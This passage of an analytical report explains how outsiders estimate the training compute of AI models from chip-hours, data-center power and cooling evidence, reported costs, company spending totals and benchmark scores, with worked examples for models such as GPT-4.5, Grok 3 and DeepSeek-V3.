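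The corresponding weakness is that chip-hours don't show what the chips were doing. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of Beam's 21.9 days of pre-training, and an outsider would have counted that time as training if Reflection had not mentioned it. The ALLaM developers give about 5 million chip-hours for the "entire training period" of several models, so nobody can tell from that figure how many chip-hours any one model took.

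Meta's smaller models may be another example. If Meta trained them on the same 15.6 trillion tokens as the 405B model, the hours on the model card imply a utilization of 26% for the 70B model and only 14% for the 8B one. Small models can run efficiently on H100s. In *Deep Ignorance*, a model of about 7 billion parameters reached 56%. So the hours for Llama 3.1 8B probably include other work or a lot of idle time. Assuming 40% utilization for the 8B model would give almost three times the 6ND figure.

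Errors of this kind make estimates too high. The method can also miss compute, because a developer's chip-hours don't include work done on other companies' machines. As Erben and colleagues point out, this matters when a developer uses a closed model through its provider's interface, for example to generate training data. The provider's chips do that work, and only the provider knows how long it took.

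## Finding the cluster and the length of the run from public evidence

The hardware formula requires a number of chips and a length of time, and developers of closed models rarely publish both. An outsider can sometimes work them out by finding the data center where the developer trained the model. A cluster of 100,000 chips uses more than 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity, so it leaves traces in permits, contracts and satellite images. These usually show how many chips a site could hold. It is harder to find out how many chips the developer used to train a particular model, and for how long.

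### Linking a model to a site

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | The site, sometimes the type and number of chips | Seldom gives the length of the run |
| Press report | Chip orders and opening dates | Often describes plans |
| Cloud contract | Whose data centers the developer rents | Seldom names a building |
| Permit | Power capacity, owner, number of buildings | Plans change after the permit |
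| Satellite image | When buildings and cooling equipment were ready | Doesn't reveal the user |
| Job advertisement | Who is hiring near a site, and for what equipment | Seldom mentions a model |
| Knowledge cut-off and release date | Outer limits for the run | Can be many months too wide |

The best public evidence is a statement from the developer. OpenAI wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it trained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia GB200 systems at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, but it did not give the number of chips or the dates of the run.

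When no public statement identifies the cluster, contracts can narrow the search. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips that year and used Microsoft's data centers. The search for the cluster used for a model OpenAI trained in 2024 could therefore start with Microsoft's largest sites.

Local records sometimes give an exact chip count. Documents that xAI filed with a development authority in Atlanta list 11,000 H100s, according to site data published by Globaia. xAI shares the building with other tenants, so an estimate based on satellite images of the building's cooling equipment would have been wrong.

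Which company uses a data center is often a guess. The *Google Omaha* entry in Epoch AI's directory of data centers lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative. The directory is also incomplete. Its *Methodology* estimates that the directory covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%.

An estimator dates a run by finding the earliest it could have started and the latest it could have ended. A run on the whole cluster can't begin before the buildings have power and cooling, and pre-training has to end before the model's release. Remarks by executives can narrow the window. The knowledge cut-off, the date of the newest text in the training data, is less useful. Some training must have taken place after that date, but developers may collect their data long before a run starts or add newer text near the end.

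### From a building to a number of chips

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the chips inside can use. Epoch AI identifies the type of equipment in satellite images, counts the units and fans, and measures the fans. It then estimates the cooling capacity with a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products.

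One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the formula gives 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts for every 3 gallons per minute, which gives 211.7 MW.

Most checks agree less closely. Epoch AI's cooling-based estimates fell between 77% and 118% of other reference values, and it expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) puts the chip building there at about 300 megawatts, a fifth as much. Standard Amazon buildings have no cooling fans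 visible from above, so the method doesn't work on them.

Permits are another way to estimate power capacity. Data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and these normally need an air-quality permit that lists their number and size. Forty generators of 2.5 MW each suggest a facility of about 100 MW. But backup capacity can be well below the site's peak demand, increasingly so at the largest sites.

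The next step converts power into chips:

chips = facility power / (facility overhead × server overhead × power per chip)

The facility overhead covers cooling and other building equipment. The server overhead covers the processors, memory, fans and networking around the AI chips. In the documentation for its model database, Epoch AI uses 1.82 for servers, because Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts (kW) while the chips account for only 5.6 kW. It uses 1.08 for the facility in 2025, a figure it takes from Google's efficiency disclosures. For a 100 MW facility full of H100s, which draw 700 watts each:

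1. 100 MW / 1.08 = 92.6 MW for computing equipment
2. 92.6 MW / 1.82 = 50.9 MW for the chips
3. 50.9 MW / 700 W = about 73,000 chips

This estimate is probably too high. Epoch AI chose these factors to estimate electricity use from a known number of chips. The 1.08 reflects average use at a very efficient company, but a building's capacity also has to cover the hottest days of the year. For data centers, Epoch AI therefore uses a facility overhead of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. It also applies a factor of 1.14 for computing equipment outside the AI servers.

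| Facility overhead | Other computing equipment | Server overhead | H100s in a 100 MW facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | – | 1.82 | 73,000 |
| 1.2 | 1.14 | 1.82 | 57,000 |
| 1.4 | 1.14 | 1.82 | 49,000 |

The estimator also has to know whether a published power figure includes cooling. Value the Markets' *OpenAI and Oracle show off Stargate AI data center in Texas* gives about 900 MW for the eight buildings at Abilene, with about 60,000 GB200 chips in each, or 1.9 kW per chip. After comparing six sources, Epoch AI settled on 147 MW per building, or 2.45 kW per chip, which is 1.3 times as much. According to Epoch AI, a facility's total power is usually also 1.3 times that of its computing equipment, so the 900 MW may leave out cooling.

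Chip names cause errors too. Strictly, a GB200 is a unit with two B200 chips, but people often use the name for a single chip. Data Center Dynamics repeats a Bloomberg report that OpenAI and Oracle planned to install 64,000 GB200s at Abilene by the end of 2026, which could mean 64,000 chips or 128,000. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* has the right unit in its headline, but the text gives the figure as 100,000 server racks. Each rack holds 72 chips, so that many racks would hold 7.2 million chips and need about 18 GW, roughly 15 times the planned capacity of the Abilene site.

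Epoch AI measures a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, meaning its total 8-bit speed divided by that of one H100. A B200 counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear* lists 205,000 H100-equivalents at Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona. About 58,000 are in the two older buildings, and the other 147,000 correspond to roughly 65,000 B200s. That makes about 123,000 actual chips in total, close to the 130,000 that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate.

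### GPT-4.5 and the Goodyear site

Epoch AI used this kind of evidence to estimate how much OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Epoch's ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it sees a 10% chance that the true value is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 396 million |

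The last row multiplies the two low values together and the two high values together. This exaggerates the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent, the 80% range is about 107 to 320 million chip-hours, with a central value of 185 million. A later section converts these chip-hours to FLOP.

Epoch AI bases the number of chips on the size of the Goodyear cluster, which it took from its own analysis of satellite images and an outside estimate. It doesn't say which source gave which bound. It assumes that the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. The low value of 90 days fits a run from the end of May to the start of September. The high value of 165 days is slightly longer than those five months, so it allows for a start in April or an end in October. One piece of evidence for the start date is a mid-2024 statement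 by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, that OpenAI had only recently begun training its next tier of model.

Later evidence conflicts with the estimated number of chips. Epoch AI's own timeline of the Goodyear site, updated in July 2026, shows only one building operating during those months. That building held about 29,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the low end of the range. The second building opened in January 2025, after the supposed end of the run. These dates are uncertain because Epoch AI inferred them from the intervals between satellite images, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues place the second building in 2024.

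OpenAI's own account helps explain the conflict. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, who said in a discussion of the training run that the compute they needed "was not available as part of one cluster", so OpenAI trained the model on several clusters at once. Goodyear alone, with 29,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, would have supplied 63 to 115 million chip-hours.

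Epoch AI's range can still be right if it counts the chips used in the run at every site. In that case OpenAI needed between 11,000 and 71,000 H100s outside the first Goodyear building. The lower half of Epoch AI's range seems more likely, because even if the second building was ready in time, Goodyear had only about 58,000 chips, and a run on 100,000 would have needed another 42,000 elsewhere.

### Grok 3, Grok 4 and Colossus

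The link between xAI's Grok models and its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is firmer, because xAI publicises the site. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI brought Colossus online with 100,000 H100s over the Labor Day weekend at the start of September 2024. Elon Musk announced in early January 2025 that pre-training of Grok 3 was complete. His post, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, doesn't mention Colossus or how many chips were used. Tom's Hardware inferred both from the timing, although its headline presents the 100,000 H100s as confirmed by Musk.

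The two dates are about 120 days apart, so 100,000 chips could have worked for at most:

100,000 × 120 × 24 = 288 million chip-hours

If xAI spent the first month getting the new cluster to run reliably, the total falls to 216 million. It could also exceed 288 million. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* states that the company then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days, so some of the new chips may have joined the run before January. The same page gives both 200,000 and 180,000 H100s, so the company's count isn't exact.

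Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 would require 45% utilization for the full 288 million hours. That is possible but well above the central value of 27% suggested in the previous section. Epoch AI rates the estimate as high-precision, which seems generous unless xAI had extra chips or trained partly in an 8-bit format.

For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours, which 200,000 chips could supply in 51 days. It based this on what was known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up its training, not on observation of the run. The same analysis puts the electricity used at 310 gigawatt-hours, but that figure was calculated from the chip-hours, so it can't confirm them. Combined with Epoch AI's separate estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the hours imply a utilization of 57% of the 16-bit peak. That is high enough that either xAI used some 8-bit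 training or one of the two estimates is off.

Power offers a rough check on the cluster's size. With Epoch AI's server overhead factor of 1.82, 200,000 H100s need 255 MW before cooling. R&D World gives an estimate of 250 MW for the doubled cluster, slightly too little to run every server at full power. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) gives about 300 MW for a later stage, when the site also had some 30,000 GB200s. These figures make a cluster of roughly 200,000 chips plausible but are too imprecise to distinguish 180,000 from 200,000.

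### Models from 2026

GPT-6 Astra's training cluster is better documented than those of most closed models. OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That number is consistent with Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, which put the operating capacity of the site, in Abilene, at 0.3 GW earlier in 2026, enough for about 122,000 chips at 2.45 kW each.

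The length of the run is much less certain. *GPT 6*, an online collection of statements, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on 12 March 2026 that the company was training a model at the first Abilene site that he thought would be the best in the world. The collection suggests he meant GPT-6, but he may have meant GPT-5.5, which OpenAI also trained at Abilene and was calling its latest model by the end of April.

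If Altman did mean Astra, the run had begun by 12 March, 175 days before the release on 3 September. The 90 to 120 days that Infobae reported would fit into that period and leave at least 55 days for later training and testing, but this doesn't confirm the reported duration.

Finding the right site isn't enough, because a training run may use only part of it. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 at Goodyear, which had 205,000 H100-equivalents by then. But according to Lockwood, MAI-Base-1, the model it was developed from, used only 8,192 GB200 chips. These are equivalent to about 19,000 H100s, or 9% of the site's capacity. An estimator who assumed that Microsoft had used all of Goodyear would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 11.

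### When the run and the site don't match

A large site can run many jobs at once. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could complete that many runs every month. A developer's computing capacity can also grow while its next model takes less compute to train. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

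Some chips at a training site may be serving customers instead. *Why does OpenAI need six giant data centers?* reports that OpenAI was using Abilene both to train models and to run ChatGPT when only part of the site was open. Satellite images can't distinguish the two uses, because the chips need power and cooling either way.

Training across several sites causes the opposite error. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, describe how each site holds a copy of the model and processes a share of the data in proportion to its number of chips, and the sites regularly combine their updates. In their example, one campus has 100,000 chips and another has 75,000, so an outsider who found only the larger campus would miss 43% of the compute. Patel and colleagues report that Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra across several data centers, and Microsoft has since planned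 fast links between its largest AI sites. For companies with such links, one site's capacity is not an upper limit on the compute used in a training run.

Announced capacity can also be years ahead of working capacity. Musk announced that Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data center, had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* describes a satellite image from Epoch AI that showed only about 350 MW of cooling. xAI advertised 550,000 Blackwell chips for the site. Split among that many chips, 350 MW is 640 watts each, less than an H100 draws without its server, so most of them can't have been running.

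Even capacity that exists now may not have been available during the training run. Epoch AI's list of the largest data centers puts Abilene at about a million H100-equivalents, or roughly 450,000 Blackwell chips. Using that figure for Astra would give more than four times the number of chips OpenAI reported.

The release date is a poor substitute for the end of the training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's run probably ended in September, about five months before OpenAI released the model. Counting from the start of the run in May to the release would give about 300 days, almost twice Epoch AI's high estimate of the run's length. For Grok 3, the gap between the end of the run and the release was only about six weeks, so no standard correction works for every developer.

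If the developer has stated how many chips it used for the run, that number should replace the site's capacity. Otherwise, a reasonable guess is that a company's flagship model used half to all of the site's working chips. Meta used two thirds of its cluster for Llama 3.1 405B, and Astra's reported 100,000 chips would have been about four fifths of the chips at Abilene at the time of Epoch AI's review. For a smaller model or a side project, the share could be a tenth or less, as it was for MAI-Base-1.

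## Converting a reported cost into compute

Executives who won't discuss chips or parameters sometimes mention what a model cost to train. Dividing that sum by the price of one chip for one hour gives chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the hardware formula:

training compute = dollars / price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

The factor of 3,600 converts hours into seconds. With H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilization, each dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a run at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million. The largest errors come from using an hourly price that doesn't match what the reported cost covers.

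### What the sum covers

A developer can truthfully give several different costs for the same model. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) worked out how to account for these costs and applied their method to GPT-4, among other models. The table adds a rental figure from Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), which Visual Capitalist's *Charted* reproduces. The last column shows the compute an outsider would estimate by treating each cost as rent, at the rate that makes the rental row match Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

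| What the sum covers | Cost of GPT-4 | Compute if read as rent |
|---|---|---|
| Final run: loss of hardware value, plus electricity | $40 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Final run: rent at cloud prices | $79 million | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| All development: loss of hardware value | $90 million | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The first and third rows are amortized costs, which count only the value that hardware loses while a project uses it. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020, or about $31,000 with its share of the server and network. Their formula converts the $31,000 into $1.13 an hour for a new chip, before electricity. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), assumed that developers replace hardware after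 two years. Spreading the $31,000 over that period gives $1.75 an hour, so even two amortized costs may not be comparable.

Cost estimates based on cloud prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on amortizing the hardware. Cottier and colleagues think the amortized figures are closer to what large developers pay, because most own their chips or have private rental deals. If a developer reports an amortized cost and an outsider divides it by a cloud rental price, the estimate will be about half the true compute.

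Staff and experiments cause errors in the other direction. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, staff pay including shares made up 29–49% of the development cost. They also estimate that all the compute used in development comes to between 1.2 and 4 times the final run, with a median of 2.2. Suppose a company spent $100 million developing a model on its own H100s:

1. Staff took 40%, which leaves $60 million for hardware and electricity.
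2. Dividing by 2.2 leaves $27 million for the final run.
3. At an amortized $1 per chip-hour, that paid for 27 million chip-hours.
4. At 40% utilization, the run took 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Treating the whole $100 million as rent at $2 an hour would give 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 1.8 times too high. If the company had rented its chips, the same calculation would be 3.7 times too high, because the price error would no longer offset the others.

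Two older open models allow a partial check of this conversion. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues' method puts the run at $1.5 million in rent or $700,000 in amortized costs. Converting the $1.98 million to chip-hours would therefore have given an overestimate by a factor of 1.3 at their rental rate, or 2.8 at their amortized rate. For BLOOM, a model from an international research project, the final run used 37% of the project's energy. Converting the whole project's budget would have overestimated the final run's compute by a factor of about 2.7.

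Epoch AI does not appear to have updated the study. It covers models published up to the end of 2023, and its web summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), still gives the results from June 2024. However, Epoch AI has continued to collect cost estimates in its model database. Poleg charts them up to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier* and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4.

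### The price of a chip-hour

Epoch AI converted OpenAI's 2024 spending into compute at $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, a range around a typical market rate of $2. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same range for two Chinese companies' H800s, which have the H100's peak speed but slower links between chips. The figures in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, work out to about $2.05 per H800-hour.

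Denain and Wu published their range in March 2026, but they studied spending only through September 2025. Good evidence on what developers paid in 2026 is scarce. For Blackwell chips, the best available figure is the $2.50 to $3.50 an hour that Infobae assumed for GPT-6 Astra. The table uses the middle of that range.

| Chip | Price per chip-hour | FLOP per dollar at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
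| A100, 2022 | $1.71, from the rental estimate for BLOOM | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100 or H800, 2024–2025 | $2 | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| B200, 2026 | $3 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

The conversion should use the price the developer agreed to when it obtained the chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that date by subtracting the training time and another two months from a model's publication date. Stanford HAI reports that the cost of a given level of hardware performance falls by 30% a year. At that rate, using a price from one year too late makes the compute estimate 1.4 times the correct value, and using a price from two years too late makes it twice the correct value. The 30% rate is an average across generations of chips, and the rent for a particular chip can depart from that trend when supply is short.

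List prices are also misleading, because large customers negotiate discounts. Cottier and colleagues therefore use the advertised price for a three-year commitment, even for shorter rentals. The AI Index puts the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B at $170 million, or about $5.50 for each of the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta reported. At $2 an hour, the run would have cost $62 million. An outsider who mistook the $170 million for Meta's own figure and divided it by $2 would get 2.8 times the number of chip-hours that Meta reported.

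Reported costs are hardest to convert for companies that design their own chips. Google doesn't pay a retail price for its TPUs or publish what they cost to make. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to manufacture and would have been priced at about $12,100 if Google had sold it like a comparable Nvidia chip. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200. With the same allowances for servers, networking and depreciation as before, that gives a cost to Google of about $0.38 an hour for a new TPU v4, before electricity. The low and high estimates give $0.16 and $0.90.

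For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the amortized cost is $30 million and the AI Index's rental figure is $192 million. If Google quoted a cost from its own accounts, dividing it by a cloud price could therefore underestimate the compute by a factor of about six. The rental calculation is more suitable for models from a company that rents TPUs from Google, because that company pays a customer's price.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a test

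DeepSeek-V3 has both a published cost and a reliable operation count. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million. An outsider who knew only this sum and the type of chip, the H800, would get:

| Price per chip-hour | Utilization | Chip-hours | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 30% | 1.9 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| $2 | 40% | 2.8 million | 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
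| $1.50 | 50% | 3.7 million | 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the range contains the correct figure and the middle row's estimate is only about 20% too high.

This test is unusually easy, though, because DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a price that was bound to fall within the outsider's range. The cost also covers almost exactly what an estimator wants to know, and it comes with a breakdown that an executive's round number rarely has. Pre-training took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, extending the model's context took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

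DeepSeek trained the model partly in an 8-bit format, so an outsider could reasonably have used the chip's 8-bit peak speed with the usual 30–50% utilization. That gives 4.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The whole range is too high because the operation count implies a utilization of only about 17% of the 8-bit peak, or 33% of the 16-bit peak. The upper end of the range also exceeds the EU threshold.

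*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) shows how much a compute estimate depends on the assumed price per chip-hour. Its formulas predict 2.5 million chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, close to the reported number, but a cost of only $2.9 million, or $1.16 per chip-hour. Dividing DeepSeek's published cost by this price would give 4.8 million chip-hours, 1.7 times the reported number.

#### How people misread the figure

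The $5.6 million covers only the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, though many people took it to be the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek's report explicitly excludes earlier research and smaller experiments, and the sum doesn't cover staff or the purchase of the chips. It also doesn't cover training DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, whose cost DeepSeek disclosed separately. If V3's development used 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, as Cottier and colleagues assume for other models, the compute alone would have cost $7 million to $22 million at the same price.

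*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. Those models would have cost about $280 million each, which would buy 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization. That is about five times Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The claim probably compares V3's final run with a broader measure of spending, or with runs priced at a much higher hourly rate.

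*LLMs4All* (2025) compares V3's $5.6 million with $50–100 million for GPT-4. This is fairer, since the AI Index's estimate of $79 million is also for renting chips for the final run. At $79 million, GPT-4 cost 14 times as much as V3, because it used about 6.4 times as much compute and each operation cost about 2.2 times as much. The comparison is useful for judging the two training runs, but it doesn't show what either company spent on the work that made its run possible.

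Checks of a reported cost can also be wrong. In an example from *DeepResearchEval* (2026), an AI fact-checker correctly rejects a statement that V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours, which is a thousand times too many. But it also describes the $5.6 million cost as a community estimate that DeepSeek never reported, although the figure is in the first table of DeepSeek's paper. Dividing the cost by the chip-hours would have exposed the chip-hour error, because the result is a fifth of a cent per hour, far below the rental price of an H800.

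### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large

The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing. He reported in a note to a February 2025 article that Anthropic had told him the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, H100s at $2 an hour and 40% utilization give 1.4 to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Hourly prices of $1.50 to $3 and utilization of 30–50% widen the range to between 7 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a central value of 3.4 × 10²⁵. Both ends of its range are more than 1.5 times those of the wider range above, so Epoch AI must have assumed a larger sum or cheaper compute. The top of its range matches the limit in Anthropic's message, which is stronger evidence than the cost because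 it needs no conversion.

On the cost evidence alone, the lower half of Epoch AI's range seems more likely. However, Anthropic also trains on chips from Amazon and Google, which are both investors in the company, so it may not pay the market rate. The reported cost may also include experiments, in which case the final run used less compute than the calculation suggests. Or Anthropic may have built the model on an earlier one and counted only the new training, in which case the model's total compute was higher.

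Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "a few $10M's". The same conversion gives a wider range, which contains the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI inferred independently from the model's benchmark scores, so the two estimates provide a loose check on each other.

Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral, took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, based on a known training cost and the prices of the cloud provider Scaleway. Epoch AI's list of large models doesn't give the cost or the hourly price. At 30% utilization, this much compute would take about 10 million H100-hours, or $21 million at $2 an hour. The AI Index puts the model's cost at $41 million, but that figure can't serve as a check if the Index calculated it from Epoch AI's compute estimate.

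The estimate for Mistral Large is 10% above the EU threshold. Assuming an hourly price just over 10% higher would have put it below the threshold, and in the DeepSeek-V3 test, ordinary differences in price and utilization changed the result by a factor of 3.3. The cost evidence therefore isn't precise enough to determine whether Mistral Large exceeds the threshold.

### Company totals as a ceiling

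Total spending is often easier to find than the cost of one model. OpenAI's figures for 2024 come from documents that investors received that September and journalists later saw. They show $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running models, and $1 billion for research compute amortized over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which makes research spending $2 billion and total research and development spending about $5 billion. The documents included projections for the last quarter, but Epoch AI considers the totals roughly right because they fit OpenAI's reported revenue and losses.

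At $2 an hour and 40% utilization, $5 billion buys 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is an upper limit on the compute for all of that year's training and research, and far more than any one model used. Epoch AI estimates that, out of about that much spending, roughly $480 million went to the final training runs of models OpenAI released, less than a tenth of the total. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $480 million. Even the $3 billion that OpenAI labelled as training would give more than six times the compute of those final runs combined, and nobody outside the company knows how it separated training from research.

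Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller companies that published their spending before going public:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the spending paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These totals are 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs, well above Cottier and colleagues' median of 2.2 times, because the totals include research that didn't belong to any particular released model.

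An estimator could take 10–20% of a company's research and development compute as a rough budget for its final runs, then divide it among the models released in that period. But the shares are estimates, which Denain and Wu got by converting training compute into dollars, assuming utilization of 15–35% for pre-training and the same $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and without that model's family it falls to about 12%.

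The spending must also come from the right period. Denain and Wu match spending to models released one quarter later, because companies pay for the compute months before a release. For a fast-growing company, an old total may not even be a valid upper bound. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year, so the previous year's total would be only about a quarter of the current one.

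## Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Nearly every developer publishes test scores for a new model, even if it keeps the chips, the parameter count and the cost secret. An outsider can estimate the model's training compute from how much other developers needed to reach the same scores. Epoch AI used this method, called benchmark imputation, for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several other closed models. The method gives usable estimates for ordinary language models from 2024 but is unreliable for most newer ones.

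### Why scores say anything about compute

Developers often train several models of different sizes with the same methods and similar data. Within such a family, scores rise steadily with compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzes the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A single number per model, roughly a weighted average of its scores, captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Within a family, this number rose in an almost straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9), so each tenfold increase in compute raised it by about the same amount.

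The line differed between families:

capability = b + k × log(compute)

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the family's efficiency, which depends on its design, data and training methods. A closed model's scores show its capability, but its developer discloses neither b nor the compute. As Nikolić points out, an outsider can't tell whether such a model is ahead because of better algorithms, better data or greater size. Benchmark imputation therefore assumes that the closed model is about as efficient as a set of reference models.

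### Epoch AI's procedure

Epoch AI used these steps for models from 2024:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, both for the closed model and for models of known compute.
2. Fit a curve to the Llama 3 models alone, and drop any reference model that scores below it for its compute.
3. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the remaining models' scores against the logarithm of their compute.
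4. Find the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score.
5. Take the median of the results.

The curve is S-shaped because scores level off near the guessing rate at the bottom and near the maximum at the top. Reading it backwards takes two lines:

share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

log₁₀(compute) = midpoint + ln(share / (1 − share)) / steepness

The floor is the score from random guessing, and the midpoint is the log₁₀ of the compute at which a model's score is halfway between the floor and the ceiling.

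The second step matters a great deal. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, Epoch AI found that scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4o scored 49%. Comparing it with one reference model at a time gives:

| Reference model | Training compute | GPQA Diamond score | Implied compute for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 33% | 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
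| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 51% | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 42% | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The highest result is about 120 times the lowest. On this test, the second step would keep DeepSeek-V2 but remove GPT-4, which scored far lower than a Llama 3 model would with the same compute.

Some of the "known" compute figures for reference models are also estimates. Epoch AI's documentation gives Mistral Large as an example of a reference model, but its figure is the cost-based estimate described in the previous section. The figure for GLM-4, a Chinese model, depends on a parameter count that Epoch AI calls speculative. Any error in these figures carries over to the estimate for the closed model, so open models whose developers reported both parameter and training token counts are safer references.

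### The leave-one-out test

To check the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute is known and estimated their compute from the other models. In the last three rows, it left out the whole Llama 3 family. Epoch AI doesn't name the model sizes in these rows, but the true compute values match those of the 8B, 70B and 405B models.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
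|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B, with family | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
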